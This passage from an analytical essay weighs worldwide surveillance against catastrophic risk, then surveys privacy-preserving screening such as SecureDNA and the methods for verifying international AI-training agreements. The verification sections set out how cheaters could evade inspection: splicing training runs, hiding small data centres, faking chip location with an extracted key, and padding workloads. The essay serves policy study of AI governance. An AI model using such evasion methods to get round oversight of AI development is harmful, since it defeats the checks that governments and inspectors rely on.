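Hungary's attempt did not work. Roughly 100,000 or more people marched through Budapest in June 2025, and the police then announced that they would not fine the marchers. The size of the crowd made enforcement impractical as well as unpopular. An automated system could have identified all of the marchers and issued the fines by itself, so a crowd's size may not always protect it.

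### A thousand innocent people for each plotter

Even an honest government with excellent technology would accuse many innocent people, because almost everybody is innocent. If one person in a million is dangerous, as Bostrom guesses, a world of 8.2 billion has 8,200 dangerous people. A detector that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would flag about 8.2 million innocent people.

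The detector would flag 8,118 dangerous people and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people. If the police arrested everyone it flagged, 99.9 per cent of those arrested would be innocent.

Those figures are for a single check of each person. If the system checked everyone again each day and its mistakes were random, it would flag about 2.5 billion innocent people at least once in a year.

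A government could respond to an alert with another check instead of an arrest, though, just as doctors use a cheap test to decide who needs a better one. In the next table, everyone who fails the first check goes through an equally accurate second one, and anyone who fails that goes through a third.

| Checks completed | Innocent people still under suspicion | Plotters still under suspicion | Plotters missed so far |
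|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 million | 8,118 | 82 |
| 2 | 8,200 | 8,037 | 163 |
| 3 | 8 | 7,956 | 244 |

After two checks, about half of the remaining suspects are guilty, and after three, nearly all are. So the objection that false alarms would overwhelm the police is weaker than it seems. If each of the 8.2 million alerts took an hour to review, one round of checks would occupy about a million officers for a working day.

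But each extra check also lets more plotters go. If plotters had a pathogen that could kill billions, missing even one could be disastrous. A government that feared this would have to flag people on much weaker suspicion, which would raise the number of innocent suspects again.

The table also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but they probably would not. A chemistry teacher who buys unusual ingredients and reads about explosives may look suspicious to every check. If the second check cleared only 90 per cent of the innocent people, 820,000 would remain, about 100 for each plotter, the same proportion as in Bostrom's example of preventive imprisonment.

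Nobody could easily confirm that the detector was this good, either. Testers could easily measure how often it accuses innocent people, because there are plenty of them to test it on. But to be 95 per cent sure that it catches at least 99 per cent of plotters, they would need to try it on about 300 real plotters without missing any, and fewer than 300 people are known to have tried to destroy civilisation.

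### Comparing the two risks

Someone deciding whether to build such a system has to compare two dangers. Surveillance is worth it only if:

**catastrophe risk removed × loss from the catastrophe > tyranny risk added × loss from the tyranny**

The left side should include only catastrophes that surveillance would prevent, which mostly excludes wars between states and AIs that escape from well-run laboratories. The right side also leaves out ordinary drawbacks, such as expense and the discomfort of living on camera, and counting them would make the test harder to pass.

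Caplan estimates the risk of tyranny over a thousand years at 0.1 per cent if the world stays divided and 25 per cent if it unites. If uniting the world caused the whole difference, it would add about 25 percentage points of risk. If tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad, a surveilling world government would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least as much over the same period to be justified.

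A danger with a 25 per cent chance of occurring over a thousand years has a yearly chance of only about one in 3,500. Anyone who thinks there will soon be a 1 per cent chance each year that individuals devastate civilisation would find surveillance well worth that risk, provided it worked.

The losses may not be equal, however. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold would kill about 1.2 billion people, and the survivors could rebuild. A thousand-year tyranny over 8.2 billion people would govern about 112 billion lives, assuming a lifespan of 73 years. If oppression took away just over 1 per cent of the value of each life, the total loss would match 1.2 billion deaths. If the tyranny were more than four times as bad as the catastrophe, no reduction in catastrophe risk could justify the system on Caplan's figures.

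People who believe that life under a tyranny would still be worth living may prefer the risk of tyranny to extinction, but Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He warns those who want the world to unite against great dangers that "unification itself is the greater threat". His argument is weakest if the danger is real and near, and he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed.

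Bostrom also replies that a surveillance system might *reduce* the risk of tyranny. If people build it calmly and with good safeguards, it may forestall a worse system that a frightened government would build in a crisis. The American telephone programme is some evidence for this. It began soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the president's authority alone. Until 2006, no court had approved it under the law that the government later relied on.

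The reply depends on how a surveillance system built in calm times would fare in a crisis. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in which a government without such a system would rush to build one, and a rushed system has a 20 per cent chance of leading to tyranny. The total risk from waiting is 6 per cent. A carefully designed system with a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny looks slightly safer. But the same crisis might lead the government to strip out the safeguards, raising the risk to 20 per cent. On these numbers, building early is safer only if the safeguards would survive almost four in five such crises. The designers would therefore need safeguards that a frightened government with majority support could not easily remove.

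## Surveillance designed to protect liberty

Bostrom hopes that limiting what each official can see would make worldwide surveillance less dangerous. Several researchers have worked out how such limits could operate. They argue that the liberty a society gives up for a given amount of safety depends partly on engineering, because some searches can find their target while exposing almost nothing else.

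### The dog and the bag

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made this case in a 2018 talk, *The future of surveillance*. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything the owner carries, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a trained dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made a mistake, the officer would learn whether there was a bomb without opening any harmless bags. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer cannot easily lie about it.

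Software can do the dog's job by picking out the few records that deserve a person's attention, or by blurring bystanders' faces in police video before anyone watches it. Garfinkel thinks software is also easier to hold accountable than human analysts. Auditors can examine one program instead of thousands of people, and they can measure how often it is wrong, which hardly anybody does for a police officer's "reasonable suspicion". Software also has no personal motive to look up former girlfriends, which NSA staff apparently did often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt".

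A government that holds the data can still look at it later, though. Garfinkel's more ambitious examples are searches of records that the police never collect. When somebody robs three banks in different towns, police have traditionally gathered the records of everyone who made a call near each bank, often tens of thousands of people, and looked for phone numbers that appear in all three sets. A 2014 paper showed how to give the police only those numbers.

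One way to do this needs only school arithmetic. Each phone company chooses a secret number and raises every phone number on its list to that power. It passes the results to the other two companies, which do the same with their own secret numbers. The order makes no difference, since (7³)⁵ and (7⁵)³ are both 7¹⁵. A phone number on all three lists therefore ends up as the same scrambled value each time, and the companies unscramble only those values. (They keep only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime number, because otherwise anyone could undo the scrambling by taking roots.)

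This works because who was near all three banks is an exact question, and the records can answer it definitively. They can't do the same for who is planning a massacre, and a bad detector would accuse just as many innocent people if the data were hidden.

In a later talk he made a broader case for *privacy optimism*. Technology has mostly improved people's privacy from their neighbours but reduced their privacy from institutions. Before industrialisation, most families slept in one room, and anyone with an embarrassing question had to ask somebody they knew. But a medieval king barely knew how many subjects he had, whereas a phone company can work out from call records who is having an affair or receiving chemotherapy. The company needs to know only where to send each call. If engineers could give institutions only the information they need, institutions would have less excuse for holding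 so much. His optimism is conditional, and he thinks AI has almost certainly reduced privacy from institutions so far and will probably keep doing so in the near future.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general framework. A system has structured transparency if it enforces a decision, made in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, in which everyone learns the total but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

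Such arrangements are hard to achieve with paper documents. A barman who checks a driving licence needs to know only that the customer is old enough, but also sees a name and address. Once somebody has a copy of the information, little can stop them from passing it on. Appointing a trusted inspector adds another person who sees all the information and who must also be monitored.

Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, each with its own digital tools:

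| Component | What it guarantees | A tool that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden. |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the data | Differential privacy adds random noise to a result, so that it reveals very little about any one person. |
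| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | A digital signature is a code that only the signer can produce but anyone can check. |
| Output verification | The calculation was correct | A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Secret sharing splits a key among several holders, so that no single holder can use it. |

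A survey can use coin tosses to protect people's privacy in a way similar to differential privacy. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have broken a certain law. Each person tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The coins alone produce about 25 "yes" answers for every 100 people. If 30 people say "yes", the other five come from the 50 who answered truthfully, so about 10 per cent have broken the law. Most of the people who said "yes" did so because of a coin, and nobody can tell which ones.

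This technique is excellent for tracking an epidemic, but it cannot help find a terrorist because the noise is designed to stop anyone from learning about individuals. A search for plotters has to rely on the other components.

### A secret order and a secret list

SecureDNA, a free system that screens orders for DNA, combines all five parts. Biologists routinely buy custom-made DNA, and somebody could order the genes of a deadly virus. Manufacturers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, but an order may be a trade secret, and the list could help terrorists choose a weapon or avoid detection. SecureDNA, which its foundation launched in late 2022, keeps both the orders and the list secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) explains how it works.

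For *input privacy*, the manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. An order of 1,000 DNA letters contains 971 pieces of 30 letters. Separate servers hold a secret key for scrambling the pieces. Without a key, an attacker could apply the published scrambling formula to the genomes of known viruses and look for matches. The manufacturer disguises each piece with a random number, the key servers scramble the disguised piece, and the manufacturer removes the disguise. This gives the manufacturer the scrambled piece without revealing the key to it or the original piece to the people who run the servers. The database contains the dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key, so a match appears as two identical values.

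*Output privacy* is difficult because, although the answer is little more than "accepted", "alert" or "denied", a customer who could submit enough sequences would gradually discover what was on the list. SecureDNA therefore limits how many pieces the key servers will scramble in a given time. Adding random noise to the answers would not help, since the manufacturer needs a definite one.

For *input verification*, a biosafety officer can give a laboratory that needs dangerous DNA, for example to develop a vaccine, a signed token showing what it may order. However, no signature can prove that the manufacturer submitted the same order it is about to make. For *output verification*, the manufacturer gets a signed and dated receipt that records how many pieces the system checked and against which version of the list. The manufacturer can keep the receipt in case somebody misuses the DNA.

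For *flow governance*, the designers split the key. Their example puts five shares on five servers, and any three servers can work together to scramble a piece without assembling the whole key. The servers regularly replace the shares, so a thief would have to break into three of them between one replacement and the next. By design, nobody knows the entire list, and a scientist who discovers a new threat can add it without telling the people who run the system.

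Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed. The system would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, all closely related to a listed hazard, and the designers expect fewer than 100 first-time denials a day worldwide. A detector of bad intentions is unlikely to do as well, because it would have to guess customers' motives, whereas SecureDNA only checks the sequences they order. A wrongly suspected biologist only has to produce a permit. The test measured false alarms but did not measure how often a determined customer could disguise an order.

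Good cryptography does not guarantee a secure system. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in the software around SecureDNA's cryptography, though they did not break the cryptography itself. The worst was that the key servers could not confirm who was contacting them, which undermined the limit on queries. A later version fixed this. They also point out that one organisation, the SecureDNA Foundation, generates the key, issues the certificates and releases the software, so users have to trust it even though five servers share the key.

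When Sherman and colleagues wrote, they knew of no law requiring manufacturers to screen DNA orders. Baum and colleagues say companies voluntarily screen about 80 per cent of DNA synthesis, and accept that no software can stop a manufacturer from opting out. Privacy makes honest companies more willing to take part, but only governments can compel the others.

### Provably beneficial surveillance

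Nielsen asks whether surveillance in general could work like this. He calls the goal *provably beneficial surveillance*, a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees. Some could be mathematical, but the rest would have to be practical safeguards, because no proof can cover the real world. He offers this as an alternative to provably safe AI, because building a safe AI would not protect anyone from a malicious developer who built an unsafe one.

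He is struck by how little harm Apple seems to have done, though it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most of its targets. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because Apple cannot arrest anyone and its customers can buy another phone.

Nielsen gives three reasons to think governments could do much better than they have. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely delegated work to people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

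There is good evidence for outside oversight, since an independent board showed how little the American telephone surveillance programme had achieved, though a president later removed three of the board's members. Newer tools could let more people take part in oversight. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a project by Twitter, Microsoft and the American, French and New Zealand governments to let outside researchers audit recommendation algorithms that the companies keep private.

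SecureDNA delegates its key to more than one holder. This protects people best when the holders would distrust each other, as a police force and a civil liberties group might.

Competition is the least promising way to make surveillance protect liberty. Nielsen acknowledges that surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computing is. He admires the messaging app Signal for putting its users first, but people can't switch police forces the way they can switch messaging apps. Companies that sell surveillance systems compete to please the governments that pay them, so they will probably compete on how much they can detect. A government could change this by paying people who find privacy breaches, but only if it wanted the breaches found.

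Nielsen does not offer a design, and the cost of computing on encrypted data could rule out the most ambitious designs. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which processes data without decrypting it, needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. If computing made up a tenth of the 140 dollars a year that Bostrom allows for monitoring one person, and encryption made that computing 1,000 times as expensive, monitoring would cost about 14,100 dollars per person a year, nearly all of the world's output per head. SecureDNA's prototype, by contrast, could screen 10 billion letters of DNA a year on about 8,000 dollars' worth of computing.

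### Watching things instead of people

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from a worry like Bostrom's, that one person's share of humanity's resources might some day be enough to destroy the world easily. Measured by world output per head, that share is now about $14,500 a year. He suggests that a government could track the things a dangerous person would need instead of putting a camera around everybody's neck.

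DNA screening and inspections of enriched uranium both fit this principle. An inspector who weighs uranium learns nothing about anyone's religion or relationships. Garfinkel thinks privacy-preserving methods could also help countries check arms agreements without exposing military secrets, and proposals to verify AI agreements by inspecting chips and training runs rest on the same idea.

The principle of tracking things instead of people works only if the weapon needs something rare. To track the glass in Bostrom's imaginary nuclear bomb, or every laptop that could run a dangerous AI model, a government would have to look inside every home, and would be watching people again. Tracking some things also reveals a great deal about their owners, as tracking a phone shows where its owner goes.

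### Who holds the keys

The most general objection is that a search designed to spare people's privacy is also practical for a government to run on everybody. In *AI and Spying*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes bulk data collection from spying on conversations, which has required people to listen and interpret. If software does the listening, fewer officials hear each secret, but the state can search far more conversations because, unlike police dogs, software can be copied as often as the state likes.

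Officials can also expand what the search looks for. Someone who has trained a dog to find explosives can train another to find banknotes, and adding an entry to a digital list is even easier. Because nobody looks at the records that do not match, each addition will seem harmless, which weakens the usual argument for refusing it.

Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it announced a plan to check customers' photographs against a coded list of known images of child abuse before they reached its cloud storage. The careful design would have let Apple look at matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and would have used only images that child protection organisations in at least two countries had listed. Critics answered that governments would demand that Apple add other pictures, such as political ones. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

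Secrecy makes such additions harder to notice. If somebody added a harmless gene to SecureDNA's list, nobody could find it by reading the list, because nobody has the whole list. A laboratory would complain if the system refused its order, but people whose messages matched a secret list might never find out.

Defenders have a partial answer. Garfinkel cites 2016 work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often use zero-knowledge proofs to convince the public that it is still applying an approved rule, without publishing the details. This would expose a secret change to the rule. But somebody still has to see the details before approving them, and software cannot choose that person. Trask and colleagues accept this. They write that people should always ask of an ideal system, "ideal for whom?", and point out that a company could use perfect encryption and still manipulate its customers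 with what it learned.

The best reply is to split control of the keys, so that no single overseer has to be trustworthy. Suppose each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to misuse the system and a separate 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the police need the system.

| Key shares needed | Chance that enough holders agree to misuse it | Chance that the system stops working |
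|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree makes the system both safer and more reliable than relying on a single holder. Requiring more of them to agree gives more protection against abuse but makes the system easier to block. However, the figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one government can give orders to three of them, the chance of misuse is the chance that the government chooses to misuse the system, and splitting control adds no protection.

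Some of the holders would therefore have to live outside the government's reach. That seems possible for a list of dangerous pathogens, since no government wants a pandemic. It is much less likely for counterterrorism, where it would give foreigners a veto over police searches.

Even well-placed key-holders protect only the data inside their own system. A frightened government could still order phone companies to hand over unencrypted records. Trask and colleagues expect the tools to make such orders harder to justify, because officials could no longer claim to need a copy of the data to search it. Judges and voters could ask what else the copy was for, but in a crisis many might not care.

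## How AI rules can be verified by checking machines

Christiano's advice to watch things instead of people works best when the things are scarce and hard to hide, as the chips that train large AI models are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

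Computer chips are much easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. An engineer can memorize an algorithm, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore focus on chips. If inspectors know where the chips are and what they have computed, they may not need to monitor what people say or read.

### Shavit's design

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that many later proposals build on. Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what countries do with them. Similarly, chips that train a model to help doctors could also train one to break into computers.

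An AI model consists of a huge number of numerical values, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would see only a fingerprint of that copy, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The owner would also keep a transcript of every large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights along the way. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask for a transcript that accounts for them. Countries that make chips would track new ones so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

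Shavit deliberately excludes personal computers from the scheme, because policing what citizens do on them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". As a result, the scheme checks how people make dangerous models but not how they use them. If somebody steals a dangerous model, or secretly trains one, copies can run on gaming hardware that inspectors don't check.

### Checking one rule from start to finish

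Suppose two rival governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than a certain number of operations unless it passes agreed safety tests. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has published one of the most detailed accounts of how they could check this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

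- The work that each company declared happened as described.
- That work obeyed the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
- There are no undeclared data centres.

If all four claims are true, nobody can have broken the rule on a large scale, meaning, as Baker and colleagues define it, with thousands of high-end chips for several months. A cheater will exploit whichever claim is hardest to check, so excellent checks on three of them achieve little if the check on the fourth is weak.

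The process begins when owners report their data centres and developers report each large training run with its code, data and weights. These are some of a company's most valuable secrets, so the developer would hand them over only inside a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls every connection to the outside world and lets out little more than a pass or a fail.

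Inspectors can then count the chips in each data centre, compare the count with the manufacturers' sales records, and install cameras that show whether anyone moves a chip afterwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites.

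The inspectors also need a record of what the chips compute. The chips could log this themselves, or separate devices could measure the chips' electricity use or copy a sample of the data that passes between machines.

### Re-running samples

To test whether a declared training run really happened, inspectors can repeat parts of it. Developers save a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors choose two consecutive copies at random, train from the earlier one on the declared data, and check whether the result closely matches the later one. The match may not be exact, because the hardware adds small random variations.

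Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose 1 per cent of the segments are false. Each segment chosen at random has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Repeating 300 segments therefore gives the inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. The number needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so they would repeat 3 per cent of a run with 10,000 segments and 0.03 per cent of a run with a million.

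A more cautious cheater might falsify only 0.1 per cent of the segments. The same 300 checks would then have a 26 per cent chance of catching him, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. The lower chance of detection is tolerable if he falsified the records to free up chips for a secret project, because he would gain only a thousandth of the computing time.

Splicing, in which a cheater joins parts of two different training runs and presents them as one, is more dangerous because every segment is genuine except the one at the join. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would find that segment only 3 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, inspectors would have to repeat 95 per cent of the run.

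Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment. These tests can check, for example, that the weights do not jump suddenly and that the model remembers the data it has just seen better than other data. Developers could also be required to use the training data in a provably random order, so that they cannot arrange it to produce a result they planned in advance. But this defence does not suit training in which the model generates its own data along the way, as often happens in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also caution that the tests have been tried only in limited experiments and that someone may invent a new attack.

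### Accounting for the chips' time

Re-running samples of computing jobs can confirm what a company declared, but it cannot reveal a job the company left out. To detect omissions, inspectors compare the declared work with the amount the chips could have done, much as a tax inspector compares a person's spending with their declared income.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time. The missing 5 per cent is about 1.1 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training commonly achieves about half of that, so the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in the missing time.

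Whether that matters depends on the rule, so the same equipment could be good enough for one agreement and useless for another. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is half the gap. Two others set the limit at 10²⁷, which is 500 times the gap.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres are where verification will fail first. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample but none below that size. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

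Electricity records are less useful for finding small AI sites than large ones. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate, and inspectors could visit all of them. But a site with 100 H100 AI chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of businesses that size.

Sales records help limit how many chips anyone could hide. The research group Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips with the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s would be hard to hide at one site because they would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, but a hundred sites could hide 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that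 inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Even the smaller of these, 10,000 H100s, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at half speed. That is 160 times the strictest limit and about a sixth of the loosest.

The search would get easier once an agreement was in force. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would only have to find chips bought earlier, which will gradually become outdated. Hiding a data centre also requires helpers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues give the example of an undersea data centre, which satellites would miss but which only a few companies know how to build.

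### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways, or layers, of collecting evidence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle check all four claims, so if one failed, the others could make up for it. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time.

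Inspectors would learn the most from security features inside the chips. One feature, secure boot, makes a chip run only system software with an approved digital signature. That software could issue a signed certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data the chip used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets a program work on encrypted data that the chip's owner cannot read, so inspectors could test a company's model without seeing it or showing the company their test questions.

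A cheater could attack these features by finding a flaw in the chip or getting the manufacturer to build one in. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security module that Intel had built to a high standard. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024. Software updates usually cannot repair a hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

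*Network taps* are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors can check the sample for data that does not fit the declared job. Both sides can examine the tap's design, and owners can add taps to chips they already have. Taps would have to sample because copying everything at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. They would be most informative between individual chips, but placing them there would require changes to some of the industry's most advanced and closely guarded hardware. Inspectors also could not read encrypted data unless the owner shared the key.

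*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, takes a simpler approach. It proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, a single point that all traffic must pass. Another advantage is that the two sides do not have to agree on a processor they both trust. Inspectors could compare the raw recordings of the traffic with the declared work.

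Sensors that measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals make it possible to account for how chips spend their time. A company could try to fool them by declaring the same job twice or by padding its code with calculations that it never performs. Honest companies could also have trouble, because jobs use anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of a chip's capacity, and an inefficient job might look like a secret one.

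The other three layers depend on people. *Whistleblowers* can report false declarations, hidden sites or tampering with the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees should regularly visit an office guarded by the inspecting side, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. There they could check whether the company's declarations match what they know. Governments could pay for good information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

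Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If 200 people took part and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody would is 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so secrecy would have been difficult for either. A government that divided the work among a few loyal people would find it easier to keep a secret, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know.

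Employees may accidentally reveal a violation in *interviews*, because it is hard for a group to keep a lie consistent. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

*Intelligence agencies* can look for violations through spies, hacking and intercepted messages, even when the country they are watching refuses to cooperate. But they can be deceived, and other countries may not believe what they report.

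The layers are not completely independent. For instance, a government that controls a chip factory could corrupt every chip at once. But it would need engineers and managers to do this, and any of them could blow the whistle. The human layers therefore provide their own evidence and also make the technical layers harder to defeat.

### Locks, licences and location

Some designs would make a chip enforce the rule as well as report on it. One proposal encloses the chip and a small "guarantee processor" in a case that destroys the processor's secret keys, or permanently disables the chip, if somebody opens it. Other designs give the chip a temporary licence, and in one version the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence expires.

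This could make a stolen or hidden chip almost worthless, but it would also let whoever issues the licences switch off another country's AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) predicts that many governments would refuse to buy such chips. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown, like splitting the keys to a surveillance system, would help only if those governments were really independent of each other.

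A location check gives outsiders much less power. A server sends the chip a random question, which the chip must sign with its secret key and return. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that completes the round trip within that time is at most about 100 kilometres away. A delayed answer can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than 1 million dollars over several years.

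However, the check locates the key, not the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location by putting the key in a cheap computer near the server, then ship the chip anywhere.

Limiting how fast data can flow between groups of chips would need no secrets, and inspectors would only have to check the cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything else. Answering users' questions takes little bandwidth because the answers are only text. But in simple forms of large-scale training, the groups must keep exchanging updates about as large as the model. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, sending one update over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days. However, researchers are finding ways to train with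 much less communication, which weakens this method. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Some people think all this technology is unnecessary for a first agreement. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for technical methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes furthest, proposing "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could question employees and use AI to search the files for violations.

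Inspectors could read AI companies' work logs to check rules that machines cannot easily check, such as a ban on letting AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Chip records show how much a company computed, but the logs can show why. These inspections could start soon because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes for their own purposes.

The proposal responds to worries about trade secrets by arguing that they already leak through staff who change jobs, spies and hacking. That is partly true, but whole-lab inspection would reveal everything, not just the secrets that happen to leak. A government that expected AI to decide its next war would probably refuse to show a rival all its methods, especially if its own companies were ahead. Like every other verification method, whole-lab inspection also requires a search for hidden sites, since a violator would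 do the work somewhere else.

### What the inspectors learn

The intrusiveness of verification depends mostly on the method. The readiness ratings in the table follow Ansari, who uses a four-step scale, and Baker and colleagues, who looked more closely at the methods that rely on people.

| Method | What it reveals about people | What it reveals about companies and armed forces | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
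| Counting chips on site | Almost nothing | Where data centres are and how big | Usable now |
| Location checks | Nothing, for chips in data centres | Roughly where the chips are | Near-term for software versions |
| Electricity meters | Nothing | How busy the chips are, and perhaps the type of work | Usable now for rough checks |
| Network taps | Users' data, if the tap is badly designed | Possibly code and models | Needs research |
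| Re-running samples | Users' conversations, if the rule covers deployment | Code and weights, but only inside the trusted cluster | Needs research |
| Certificates from chips | Little, if the encryption holds | What each job was, in as much detail as the rule demands | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What some employees know and whom they work with | Answers to agreed questions | Usable now, but of uncertain reliability |
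| Whole-lab inspection | Nearly everything employees write at work | Nearly everything | No new technology, but needs exceptional political will |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially anything | Potentially anything | Already in use |

Most methods of checking machines reveal far less than Bostrom's Panopticon would, since it would watch more than 8 billion people. Inspectors of large data centres would visit about a thousand buildings. Even inspecting whole labs would mainly affect the employees of a few companies, who could in principle find other jobs.

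The exception in the middle of the table matters because checking a rule about *using* a model may affect the public's privacy, even if checking a rule about *training* it does not. To confirm that a company answered its customers with the approved model, inspectors would have to re-run a sample of real conversations, so the company would have to store them. These conversations can include details about people's illnesses and marriages. The trusted cluster would stop inspectors from reading them, but a government could still demand the stored copies for some other purpose.

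Governments will want to keep inspectors out of their military data centres, but if the agreement exempts these sites, they become the obvious place to cheat. Governments could let in only a sealed meter, or agree to switch off some of the chips. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is off without learning anything about its past work. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres may be acceptable.

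More people also come under observation as the limit on computing falls. According to the same 2023 estimate, there were at most 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the limit further would eventually bring in home computers. Checking machines can therefore replace watching people only while dangerous AI requires a lot of chips.

### How ready the methods are

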